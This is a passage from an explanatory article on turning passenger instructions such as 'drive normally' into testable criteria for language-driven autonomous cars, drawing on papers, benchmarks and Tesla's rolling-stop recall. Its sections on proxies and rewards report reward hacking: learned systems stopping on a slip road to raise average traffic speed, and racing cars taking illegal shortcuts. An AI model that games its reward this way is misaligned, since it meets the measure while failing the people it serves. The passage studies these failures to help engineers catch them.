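- the uncertainty about the car's own measurements: 0.05 or 0.3

The prompt requires the language model to choose the most likely type of road the passenger mentioned if they use words such as "seems", "maybe", "not sure" or "probably". The model must also give a larger uncertainty if the passenger sounds unsure, so "The road seems dry, but I'm not sure" should give a friction of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3. It must not change how far the car may stray unless the passenger explicitly asks for it.

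This separates the passenger's best guess from their confidence in it, which a single number can't do. But the rule covers doubts about the road, not loose descriptions of driving. The prompt uses "normal" only for a type of road surface. "Drive normally" doesn't explicitly say anything about straying, and the prompt gives no default, so the language model still has to pick 3, 5 or 10 by itself.

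The starting values matter less here because the controller measures friction as it drives and corrects them. When simulated passengers wrongly described an icy road as probably dry, the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the language model. With two other controllers, it stayed safe in 19% to 78% of runs.

### Would the same words give the same numbers again?

Little of this evidence comes from repeating a request. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization* prints one set of ratings per request and runs its language model at temperature zero, the setting that makes the output most repeatable. Even so, the same two sentences led to different weights depending on whether the second was a new request or a correction. A passenger who is late and asks for safe driving because of the traffic gets a target speed of 15 m/s when the second sentence is a new request and 12 m/s when it is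 a correction.

Changing the wording can also have too little effect. "I am running late" and "I am running super late, be super fast" both produced a target of 15 m/s. Five of the six ratings were identical, and the sixth differed by one point.

Wang, Deng and colleagues provide the best evidence on paraphrases. They gave five language models many different ways of saying that the road is probably dry. Their table lists the results under the heading "Lateral", but the first-run figures are identical for all three controllers, so they are almost certainly the friction values that the models chose. Three models average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A model would produce those figures if it chose 0.9 for 99 wordings out of 100 and 0.5 for the other. GPT-4o-mini averages 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which fits a model that chose 0.5 for one wording in five and 0.9 for the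 rest.

If that reading is right, most of the models made very consistent guesses, which were wrong because the road was icy. In a second run, the models could revise their guesses using data from the first. With the researchers' own controller, their average guesses then ranged from 0.44 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.84 for DeepSeek-Chat, while the true friction averaged about 0.35.

How much the driving changes also depends on the model. When passengers on the icy road switched from aggressive requests to conservative ones, all five models slowed the car, by amounts ranging from 0.44 m/s with GPT-4o-mini to 1.51 m/s with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anvar and colleagues found a larger gap between their two judges. With the same prompt and averaged scores, the car trained with Qwen3-14B as judge was 5.2 m/s faster than the one trained with Gemma3-12B, and it crashed in 43% of its drives, compared with 1%.

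Because the choice of model matters this much, it would be safer to run the language model once for a phrase as common as "drive normally", have an engineer check the numbers, and store them. The model would then need to choose new numbers only for requests that nobody had prepared for.

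## How driving can meet the criteria and miss the intent

The car can meet every number an engineer has checked and stored for "drive normally" and still drive in a way the passenger objects to. In the table of ten imagined drives, drive 7 passed even though it followed a van at 6 m. False acceptances like this have several causes, and the right repair depends on the cause.

### A missing quantity

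The criteria leave out following distance, which let drive 7 pass and can also push a car to drive too close. Suppose a van is doing a steady 39 km/h, and the criterion requires the car behind it to average at least 40 km/h over a minute. The car starts 25 m behind the van, a gap of just over two seconds. To reach the average it has to gain about 17 m, so it ends the minute 8 m behind, a gap of about three-quarters of a second. A car that kept its distance would average 39 km/h and fail.

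The hints Baumann and colleagues print for their model car don't mention following distance either. The omission is harmless while the car is alone on the track, but it would matter once a second car joined it.

### "Reduce jerkyness!"

A criterion can also include a quantity that sounds right but measures something else. The ETH researchers scored the instruction "Reduce jerkyness!" by how far acceleration deviated from zero. For n readings of acceleration, a₁ to aₙ, the score is:

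√((a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)/n)

A lower score is better, but it doesn't always mean less jerk. The table compares two imagined three-second drives and a parked car, with a reading every half second:

| Drive | Acceleration readings (m/s²) | Root mean square acceleration (m/s²) | Root mean square jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up smoothly | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| Surges and brakes | 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 0 | 0.85 | 3.46 |
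| Parked | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first car accelerates steadily and gains 4 m/s. The second keeps switching between accelerator and brake and gains only 0.5 m/s overall. The second car scores 40% better on the ETH measure, although its jerk is more than twice as high and its passengers would feel every change.

Scoring jerk directly would rank the two moving cars correctly, but the parked car would still score better than both. The language model could have produced a parked car, because the permitted ranges for the lowest and highest speed both include zero, though none of the printed replies sets both to zero.

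The written advice for this instruction recommends setting the limits on forward acceleration and braking "close to zero". With that advice, Phi3-mini, the smaller of the two on-board models, scored 0.3 m/s², the best result in the test. It scored 11.8 m/s² without the advice, and the default settings scored 1.5 m/s². If the model got its 0.3 by limiting braking to 0.3 m/s², the car would need about 42 m to stop from 5 m/s, compared with 2.5 m at the default limit. The paper gives no speeds for these runs, so it's unclear whether the car drove gently, slowly or without any real ability to brake.

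The score for Qwen2.5-7b improved from 2.0 to 1.1 m/s² with the advice and fine-tuning. With the same two aids, the compressed version for the car's computer scored 1.5 m/s², no better than the default.

A better criterion would limit both jerk and trip time. The parked car would then fail, and so would a car that crept along so slowly that it never had to brake.

### A threshold in the wrong place

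Even a relevant quantity needs a threshold that suits the driving conditions. A minimum gap of 10 m is generous in a queue moving at 15 km/h, where it takes 2.4 seconds to cover, but at 90 km/h it takes only 0.4 seconds. An engineer can fix this by specifying the gap in seconds, but a two-second gap that is long enough on a dry road will be too short on ice.

The right speed threshold can change during the day on the same road, as in many American school zones, where a lower limit applies only at certain hours. A petition to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the limit while such zones are active. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant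 the petition. NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists no crashes. If the allegation is correct, the cars may have applied the limit that is right for most of the day, or they may have failed to detect the sign.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall is a well-documented case of a car that met a careful list of conditions and still broke the law. In October 2021, the company gave drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" software, known as FSD Beta, a choice of three style profiles. The Verge's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ beta has an ‘assertive’ driving mode* (2022) and InsideEVs both reproduce the descriptions that drivers saw on the screen:

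| Profile | Following distance | Lane changes to gain speed | Rolling stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | Larger | Fewer | Not mentioned |
| Average | Medium | Not mentioned | "May perform" |
| Assertive | Smaller | More frequent, and stays in passing lanes | "May perform" |

In a rolling stop, a driver slows down at a stop sign without fully stopping. The on-screen descriptions show that the rolling-stop feature came with both the Assertive profile and Average, the profile whose name is closest to "normal". A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2022) connects it only with Assertive.

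Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company's filing with the regulator, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

1. The driver has enabled the feature through the profile settings.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car is travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The car detects no relevant moving cars near the junction.
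5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility is sufficient on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

The conditions describe when it might be safe to roll through a junction, but none of them requires the car to stop. Most states require a full stop, as Stumpf (2022) notes in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*. New York State Senate's *§ 146. Stop* and West Virginia Legislature's *§17C-1-52. Stop* both define a required stop as "complete cessation from movement", so a car moving at even 0.1 mph has not stopped, even if the junction is empty.

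The regulator based its own case on safety. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), cites a higher risk of a crash and doesn't mention state traffic law. According to Insurance Journal, the agency also said that the federal ban on selling cars with unreasonably dangerous defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there had been no safety issues, since the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature.

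Musk's defence depends on the car seeing the junction correctly, as Stumpf points out. Condition 5 requires that no pedestrian is detected, so the car also meets it when its cameras miss a pedestrian, which is when a full stop would help most.

It is less clear whether the car missed the driver's intent. Someone who chose Assertive after reading the description may have wanted rolling stops, which plenty of people make when they drive. But the car did miss the intent of a driver who chose Average because they expected ordinary, lawful driving.

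Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and agreed on 20 January to disable the feature through a recall of 53,822 US cars. The filing dates the feature to 20 October 2020, a year before the profiles appeared, so the first condition can't exactly describe the earliest releases. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* says the recall also covered Canadian cars.

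Removing permission to roll did not guarantee that cars would stop. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles in February 2023, and that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop. The cause may have been quite different that time. A criterion for the legal duty would simply require the car's speed to reach zero before it enters the junction.

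The written conditions made the problem easy to identify because Tesla and the regulator could discuss a specific speed and a specific list. A later investigation began with drivers' reports of Teslas allegedly running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. It covered 62 complaints by December 2025, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

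### Judging by a proxy and optimising against it

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Acceleration shows why this happens. If an engineer sorts a thousand recorded trips by average acceleration, those with the lowest averages will mostly be comfortable. The measure works fairly well here because every driver was trying to get somewhere, and none of them stopped in the road to lower their average.

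A controller that minimises acceleration can choose any motion the car is capable of, and standing still scores better than all of those thousand trips. Even a strong correlation between low acceleration and comfort in the recordings is no evidence about drives that no human driver would make.

An engineer can cause the same problem by hand. If she keeps adjusting the software until it passes a check, she is also searching for drives that pass, only more slowly than a program would.

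### What happens to the attributes a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about omitted quantities. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually more of one means less of another.
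- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The machine keeps improving the proxy until it can't improve it any further.

Under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out the conditions under which the person's overall satisfaction falls as low as possible.

In an imagined example, a passenger scores a drive on progress, smoothness and following distance, and traffic limits the total to 12 points. Her satisfaction is the three scores multiplied together, so a very low score on any one of them spoils the drive. The car's proxy for her satisfaction multiplies only progress and smoothness.

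| Stage | Progress | Smoothness | Following distance | Proxy | Passenger's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Car uses the three spare points | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 20.3 | 60.8 |
| Car starts closing the gap | 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Gap shrinks further | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Gap reaches its minimum | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 34.8 | 7.0 |

The proxy rises at every stage. The passenger's satisfaction more than doubles at first, because the car can raise the proxy without giving up anything she values. Her satisfaction then falls to about a quarter of its starting value. An engineer who tested only the first improvement would conclude that the proxy worked well.

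Real driving doesn't fit the assumptions exactly. A longer following distance isn't always better, since few passengers would consider a 200 m gap on a shopping street normal. Some attributes also improve together. A car with more room in front can brake more gently, so a proxy that measures only smoothness may also preserve following distance. And most controllers search only a few seconds ahead, within limits, instead of optimising indefinitely. The result is better read as a warning about strong optimisation than as a prediction about every car with an incomplete cost function.

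### Early evidence from driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in the reward functions of 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They applied eight simple checks wherever the papers gave enough detail and found flaws in nearly all of them.

One check compares three outcomes: a car completes its trip, never sets off, or crashes on the way. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Some of the published rewards gave the crash a higher total than staying put, because the car collected points for progress before it hit anything.

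Another check is to work out how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher than driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a crash loses 50 and a parked car gets 0. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving scores higher on average when 100p − 50(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above one-third. Driving would therefore score higher than parking even if nearly two trips in three ended in a crash.

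The published rewards did badly on this check. Even the most cautious one favoured driving at a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The reward therefore gave the trained cars no reason to become as safe as those drivers, though the cars did not necessarily crash that often. Knox and colleagues also found that designers commonly set rewards by trial and error, which tends to fit a reward to one training setup.

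*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examines what happens when a more capable program optimises a flawed reward. It covers nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control. In one traffic experiment, a learning system controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was to reduce the average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars.

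A car can raise the average speed of traffic by stopping instead of merging. Suppose ten cars all average 20 m/s when one of them merges from a slip road, because the others have to slow down for it. If it stops on the slip road instead, the other nine can average 24 m/s. The average over all ten then rises to 21.6 m/s, even though one car never arrives.

In the experiment, small neural networks merged into traffic, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, and the behaviour changed abruptly as network size increased. Across the study, more capable systems often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the real goal. A reward that works with one model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

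### Newer systems

Language models can now write the reward, but a car can still satisfy it and miss the intent. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, trained cars in a racing game from a written instruction to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. GPT-4o wrote several reward functions, a learning program trained a car on each, and a model that could watch video chose the best car. A person then commented on its driving, and the process repeated for four rounds.

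The researchers used the time each car spent in contact with others as a proxy for good sportsmanship. Some cars gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, which this measure doesn't detect, so they added time spent off the course. They set the limits for both measures from the worst of five training runs of GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed racing program.

They repeated each version of the process ten times:

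| Version | Final cars within both limits | Final cars that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments clearly helped, although they all came from one of the researchers. Even a car within both limits may drive unsportingly, for instance by forcing a rival off the road without touching it. There is also no agreed standard of sportsmanship to check against. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of drives and agreed with one another only 78.5% of the time.

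Gran Turismo is a video game, but driving benchmarks have similar loopholes. In the 2026 studies of comfort limits, a visibly oscillating plan scored higher than the human driver on NAVSIM, and Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly tracked how long the car stood still. In the 2025 experiment with language models as judges, slow cars avoided collisions partly because the traffic around them drove away. These findings show that bad driving can earn a good score. They are weaker evidence that systems learn to exploit the score, because a car may drive slowly or wobble for other reasons. The illegal shortcuts in Gran Turismo are a clearer case, since they helped the cars win.

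### More criteria and hard limits

Engineers often respond to these failures by adding the missing criterion, but this works only for faults that somebody has noticed. A minimum following distance would fail drive 7, and the off-course measure catches shortcuts. Each new criterion also needs its own proxy and threshold. If ten criteria each wrongly rejected 2% of acceptable drives, independently of one another, together they would reject about 18%.

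A hard minimum stops the car from accepting a dangerously short gap in return for extra progress, but it doesn't reward the car for leaving more than the minimum. In the points example, raising the minimum following distance from 0.2 to 2 lifts the passenger's final satisfaction from 7 to 50, but the gap still shrinks to the minimum. If an engineer sets the limit at the shortest gap that is ever safe, the car may normally leave only that gap.

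Some limits are also weaker than they sound. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, describe a "hard safety veto" in the reward for a simulated car. The program scores speed, lane position, heading and stability from 0 to 1 and multiplies the four scores, so a complete failure on one makes the product zero. They write that this ensures no positive reward unless the car satisfies every safety factor. In their formula, however, the product is only one of four terms that the program adds together:

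reward = task reward + safety product + resemblance to an ideal scene + predicted resemblance to an ideal scene

Without weights, if the safety product can add at most 1 and the other terms come to 0.5, a perfect moment scores 1.5. A car that is far out of its lane gets zero for the product but still scores 0.5. The veto also makes all failures score the same on the product, since slowing down or straightening up can't raise it once the lane score is zero.

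DriveMind also ends a training run if the car collides, leaves its lane by more than 3 m or stays below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, so a parked car can't accumulate reward indefinitely. In simulation, the system completed 98% of its routes with almost no collisions. These results don't suggest that the car exploited the gap in the formula, but they don't guarantee that the veto will always work. Multiplying the whole reward by the safety scores would come closer to the veto the researchers describe, as long as the reward was never negative before the multiplication.

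A hard limit can also be impossible to meet. If a car travelling at 50 km/h must always stay two seconds, or about 28 m, behind the vehicle ahead, and a van merges 15 m ahead, the car has already broken the limit, so no plan can satisfy it at every instant. The controller needs a separate rule for restoring the gap, such as slowing gently unless a collision is close. As with the rolling stops, every limit applies to what the sensors report, so no limit can protect a pedestrian the sensors miss.

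Testing the controller on measures it doesn't optimise also helps. If it minimises acceleration, an engineer can check its drives for jerk, trip time and following distance. A controller that lowers acceleration without driving more normally will probably do worse on at least one of these. The check becomes less useful each time she adjusts the controller to pass it, so she needs to add new measures or have people watch the drives.

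Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to penalise changes to attributes that the proxy doesn't mention, which would discourage the car from closing the gap. That requires the car to measure those attributes, even if nobody has said how much they matter. The other is to let the person revise the proxy while the machine is running. In the points example, the passenger might object when the gap falls from 3 to 2. Her correction would help only if it added following distance to the formula. Changing the balance between progress and smoothness would leave the car just as willing to close the gap.

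## Checking the criteria against what people meant

An engineer can find early many of the mistakes in the criteria that a passenger could correct only after a bad ride. She can run the criteria on recorded driving, then compare the results with people's judgments. Next, she can change the instruction's meaning to see whether the driving changes, and reword it without changing its meaning to see whether the driving stays the same. This order makes sense because the first check needs only a computer and some recordings.

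### Running the criteria on ordinary driving

If most ordinary driving fails a criterion for "drive normally", the criterion is probably wrong. A rule from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDriveVLA*, shows how easily this could happen, although they wrote it for another purpose. They were training a driving model to recognise when it should carry out a navigation command and when it should hold back. Their training data came from the simulator CARLA, where a program called PDM-Lite drove the car, so none of it is human driving. They labelled each moment by what the car did over the next 2.5 seconds. These are the labels for the command to follow the road:

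| Label | Rule | Moments |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Speed above 6 m/s, average acceleration above −0.5 m/s², lateral departure under 1.5 m | 586 (23.5%) |
| Fallback | Stopped throughout, or braking harder than 2.5 m/s² on average without moving sideways | 1,019 (40.9%) |
| Cautious | Everything else | 886 (35.6%) |

"Strict" means that PDM-Lite carried out the command at once. Only 586 of the 2,491 sampled moments meet the rule, although it reads like a description of plain driving along a road. Using it as a criterion for "drive normally" would mean failing more than three-quarters of the sampled moments, even though Xie and colleagues treat PDM-Lite as an expert.

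Many of those failures probably have innocent causes. A car that is waiting at a red light, pulling away or following a slow lorry can't meet the speed condition. The share is also calculated over moments rather than metres, which gives extra weight to time spent standing still. The simulated routes may also contain more hazards than an ordinary trip.

Judging single moments causes a different problem for lane changes. Of 74 sampled moments with the command to move right, only seven count as strict, because the car has to start crossing early in the 2.5 seconds. But most lane-change moments in the data come before the car has reached the next lane. The low figure therefore reflects timing more than how well PDM-Lite changes lanes, and an engineer would do better to score each lane change as a whole.

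A high pass rate doesn't show that a criterion is right either. Human drivers almost always passed NAVSIM's comfort check, but they would also pass a criterion with no limits. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few drives that anyone would object to, so testing a criterion on them is good at finding false rejections but poor at finding false acceptances. The strict rule would produce both. It would accept speeding, because it has no maximum speed, and it would accept a car that weaves 0.6 m to each side, because that is well within its 1.5 m limit.

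Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from rules about motion and may not capture what the driver intended. Their finished model predicted the label correctly for 90.2% of 600 new moments. Like the ETH accuracy score, this figure measures agreement with the designers' rules.

### Excusing what the human driver also did

The second version of NAVSIM scores the human driver in each scene by the same rules as the car, which is possible because the scenes come from real recordings. If the human scored zero on a rule, the program waives that rule for the car.

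When the car moved 0.8 m over for a cyclist, it failed NAVSIM's lane-keeping rule. The human in the recording probably moved over too, and if so, the program doesn't count the failure. This way, the engineer doesn't have to anticipate cyclists, skips, puddles or open car doors.

The exemption has faults. It waives the whole rule, so a car that moved over by 1.6 m would get the same lane-keeping score as one that moved by 0.8 m. It also excuses the car when the human drifted carelessly. If the human stayed in the middle of the lane, a car with a good reason to move over gets no exemption. The method also needs a recording of a human in the same scene, so it can't be used to judge a new trip.

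### Comparing the verdicts with people's

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored the human driving in more than 300,000 recorded 20-second clips with EPDMS, the set of rules from NAVSIM's second version. (They presumably left out the exemption, which would have waived every zero.) They then picked out segments where the human driver scored badly and asked annotators whether the driving followed "reasonable driving practices under the current scene context".

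Based on the annotators' verdicts, only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second windows from the segments were driving failures. The annotators found it reasonable for a driver to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but unreasonable in another clip for the driver to stay in the opposite lane too long. A rule against entering that lane can't distinguish between these cases. Because the researchers chose clips that scored poorly under the rules, the 15.3% doesn't show how often the rules are wrong in everyday driving.

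The test set contains 1,083 windows, and 23.3% of them are failures. A method passes a window if its score is above a threshold, and the table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the annotators'. The last column, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance, in percent, that a method scores a randomly chosen reasonable window above a randomly chosen unreasonable one.

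| Method | Agreement, threshold 0.7 | Agreement, threshold 0.9 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every window | 76.7 | 76.7 | 50 |
| EPDMS | 66.94 | 43.95 | 57.67 |
| GPT-5.4, scoring directly | 76.71 | 72.48 | 48.59 |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 80.89 | 84.03 | 78.90 |

The first row follows from the share of failures and serves as a baseline for the others. GPT-5.4's 76.71% is no better than the result of passing every window, and its AUC is slightly worse than guessing.

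Sun and colleagues report agreement rather than separate counts of the two errors, but their figures imply a minimum number of false rejections. At a threshold of 0.9, EPDMS was wrong about 607 windows. Only about 252 windows were unreasonable, so even if EPDMS passed all of those, the other 355 errors must have been false rejections. EPDMS therefore failed at least 43% of the windows that people considered reasonable.

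DriveJudge reduces such errors by deciding which rules apply. A vision-language model receives four frames of the scene, each with a view from above, and labels each of seven rules "Useful" or "Questionable". The rules cover lane keeping, direction of travel, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, collisions, progress and comfort. A program then calculates the score from the rules labeled "Useful". In one clip, a car moves into the opposite lane to avoid roadworks. DriveJudge gave the clip 1.00, whereas under the full set of rules a zero for direction of travel would have made the whole score zero.

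To train the model, the researchers marked a rule as irrelevant whenever people had accepted a drive that scored badly on it. This teaches the model to excuse a car from a rule, but not to add one. None of the seven rules covers traffic lights, so a car that ran a red light at an empty junction could get full marks, although annotators called a clip of a car running a red light unreasonable. Even when the researchers used the human verdicts to decide which rules to switch off, agreement reached only 93.8%. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably over bad driving that the seven rules don't detect.

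DriveJudge also gave eight driving planners higher scores than EPDMS did, 0.88 to 0.92 instead of 0.82 to 0.87. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the planners are better than their EPDMS scores indicate. They may be right, but a method that mostly works by dropping failed rules will tend to raise every planner's score.

In another test, methods had to pick the better of two planned paths. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers and people checked them. DriveJudge's larger version agreed with those answers 82.8% of the time, against 56.5% for EPDMS. Before the test, the researchers removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs, about a quarter, because neither path was clearly better, for example when one car crept forward and the other stood still. A criterion that always picks one path over the other is therefore partly arbitrary.

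### Counting the two errors separately

An engineer can do the same comparison on a smaller scale. Suppose she shows people 200 recorded drives along the shopping street, and they accept 160 and object to 40. She then tries three criteria:

| Criterion | False rejections, of 160 | False acceptances, of 40 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 km/h, deviation up to 0.5 m | 48 (30%) | 6 (15%) | 73% |
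| The same, with exceptions for cyclists and children | 12 (7.5%) | 10 (25%) | 89% |
| Pass everything | 0 | 40 (100%) | 80% |

Judged only by agreement with people, a criterion that passes every drive does better than the original one. Adding the exceptions raises agreement to 89%, but it also passes four more drives that people objected to. Those drives may have passed because a cyclist happened to be nearby while the car was weaving.

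The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one false acceptance counts as much as ten false rejections, the original criterion has a weighted error total of 108 and the version with exceptions has 112. If they count equally, the totals are 54 and 22. A car company might reasonably use the first weighting for following distance and the second for a slightly low speed.

The 40 objectionable drives are also a small sample. Even if a criterion caught all of them, it could plausibly still accept up to 7% of objectionable drives in general. Ordinary recordings contain few bad drives, so the engineer will probably have to search for them, as Sun and colleagues did, or stage them on a test track.

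### Changing the instruction

A car can pass every check so far without responding to the passenger. A car that always drives at 45 km/h satisfies "drive normally" on the shopping street, but it would drive the same way if she asked for something else.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving a car two opposite instructions in the same scene. At a junction, for example, the car is told to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other. Both runs start with the same map, traffic, history and random seed. Both instructions are safe and feasible, and a program with access to the hidden targets completed each under three different seeds.

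To pass a run, the car must meet the condition for the instruction it was given, fail the condition for the opposite instruction, and meet requirements for safety, progress and timing. The benchmark's two scores are the share of single runs that pass and the share of pairs in which both runs pass. A car that always turns left would score 50% on single runs and zero on pairs.

Instructions that last for a stretch of road need an extra safeguard. Suppose the passenger asks for 3 to 7 km/h along a marked segment. The obvious formula is:

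always (if the car is in the segment, then v ≥ 3 and v ≤ 7)

A car that stops before the segment never breaks this rule, so it passes. You and colleagues therefore require the car to enter the segment, stay within the range at every reading and drive out at the other end. One of their pairs uses this range in one run and 8 to 12 km/h in the other. Four imagined cars would score as follows:

| What the car does | "3 to 7 km/h" | "8 to 12 km/h" | Pair |
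|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 5 km/h both times | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Drives at 7.5 km/h both times | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Stops before the segment both times | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Drives at 5 km/h, then at 10 km/h | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The researchers tested six main systems in CARLA on 64 pairs, with three wordings of each instruction. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| System | Successful runs, of 384 | Successful pairs, of 192 |
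|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 2 |
| SimLingo | 30 | 2 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 7 | 0 |
| OneVL | 2 | 0 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 | 0 |

Of the 118 successful runs, 110 had no successful counterpart, which gives the paper's headline figure of 93.2%. By itself, this figure mostly reflects how rarely the systems complete any instruction. They succeeded in only about 5% of their runs, and if each system's successes had fallen at random among its runs, about 91% would still have had no successful counterpart.

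Other results are better evidence that the words have little influence. LMDrive completed 14 instructions under all three wordings, which accounts for 42 of its 47 successes, but it never completed the opposite of any of them under the same wording. This suggests that it drives much the same way whatever the instruction, although the opposite instructions may also have been harder. In a separate test on recorded scenes, four systems each planned paths for two different instructions. The two reference paths were 4 m apart on average, while each system's own two paths were only 0.18 to 0.36 m apart.

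The pass conditions are also strict. Under looser conditions, SimLingo's share of successful pairs rises from 1% to 36%. But the looser conditions don't always require the car to fail the opposite instruction, so the same driving could sometimes satisfy both instructions.

You et al. ran another 30 pairs in simulations reconstructed from real roads. One was the pair contrasting 3 to 7 km/h with 8 to 12 km/h. SimLingo drove both halves of it correctly, which was the only success among 240 combinations of system and pair. Alpamayo 1.5 failed both halves. Across all 30 pairs, it had no collisions, never left the road and earned a driving score of 97.17 out of 100, but it completed none of them.

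One reason is that the driving score measures progress made within 5 m of a reference path. When asked to move one lane to the left, Alpamayo 1.5 stayed in its lane and still scored 100.

A car can complete a pair by chance, without following the instruction. You et al. point out that a system that ignored the instruction and chose at random between two valid manoeuvres could complete up to a quarter of its pairs. Repeating the runs, including some with no instruction, would help to rule this out.

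### Following instructions and refusing them

A car that obeyed every instruction would do well on a test like *Language2Drive*'s main one, but might run over a pedestrian when told to speed up. Xie and colleagues therefore test both obedience and safety. In one benchmark, they remove all traffic and turn every light green, so the car has no reason to disobey. In another, they give instructions that the situation makes dangerous, such as "speed up to 10 m/s" as somebody steps into the road.

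With its setting for prioritising instructions turned on, SimLingo's rate of following safe instructions rose from 52.4% to 55.6%, but its collisions in the dangerous scenes rose from 66 to 166. The paper's own model followed 83.0% of the safe instructions and had 38 collisions in the dangerous scenes.

The same tests show why an engineer should check the driving and not just the plan. SimLingo's developers had reported that it planned 83% of lane changes correctly, but it completed none when it had to drive them. That score may slightly understate its ability, because after one failure, all remaining turns and lane changes on the route also count as failures.

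On speed instructions, however, Xie and colleagues' model did worse than SimLingo. It missed the requested speed by 4.28 m/s on average, compared with 1.44 m/s for SimLingo in its default setting. Xie and colleagues' model predicts the result of each manoeuvre before acting, but the prediction doesn't include the requested speed. The average also leaves out routes where the car never reached the end of the stretch, so a car that got stuck would not increase the average error, whereas *Language2Drive* would count that car as a failure.

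### Why "normally" is hard to test in pairs

All these instructions have clear targets. A car is either in the left lane or not, and it can't travel at both 5 and 10 km/h at once. But "drive normally" has no exact opposite. "Drive cautiously" comes close, but a passenger might accept 42 km/h under either instruction, so a car could drive identically both times and still follow both instructions correctly.

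Comparing against a car given no instruction would be even worse. If the car already drives normally by default, "drive normally" should change nothing, and a car that ignores the instruction would behave the same as one that follows it.

A better test would put the car into another style first. The engineer could ask for very gentle driving, let the car settle, and then say "drive normally" in one run and "carry on like this" in the other. The car should return to its usual speed only in the first run. This would show that "normally" has an effect, but not that the resulting speed is what the passenger had in mind.

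### Changing only the words

If two instructions mean the same thing, the car should drive the same way for both. *ICR-Drive* tests this by running two language-driven systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on the same routes with reworded instructions. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" might become "Just up ahead, take a left", or it might keep its wording but contain typing errors. Other versions drop details or contradict the route.

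The table gives BEVDriver's results on the longer routes, with GPT-4o rewriting the instructions. A higher infraction score means fewer penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Instruction | Route completed (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.70 | 0.820 |
| Paraphrased | 50.31 | 0.882 |
| With typing errors | 50.41 | 0.821 |
| With details removed | 35.13 | 0.985 |
| Contradicting the route | 29.56 | 0.936 |

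BEVDriver had its best infraction score when the instructions left out important details. The paper explains that the car went off its route early, so it drove less and had fewer chances to collect penalties. An engineer could avoid being misled by comparing infractions only over the stretch that the car completed under every wording, or by always reporting infractions together with route completion.

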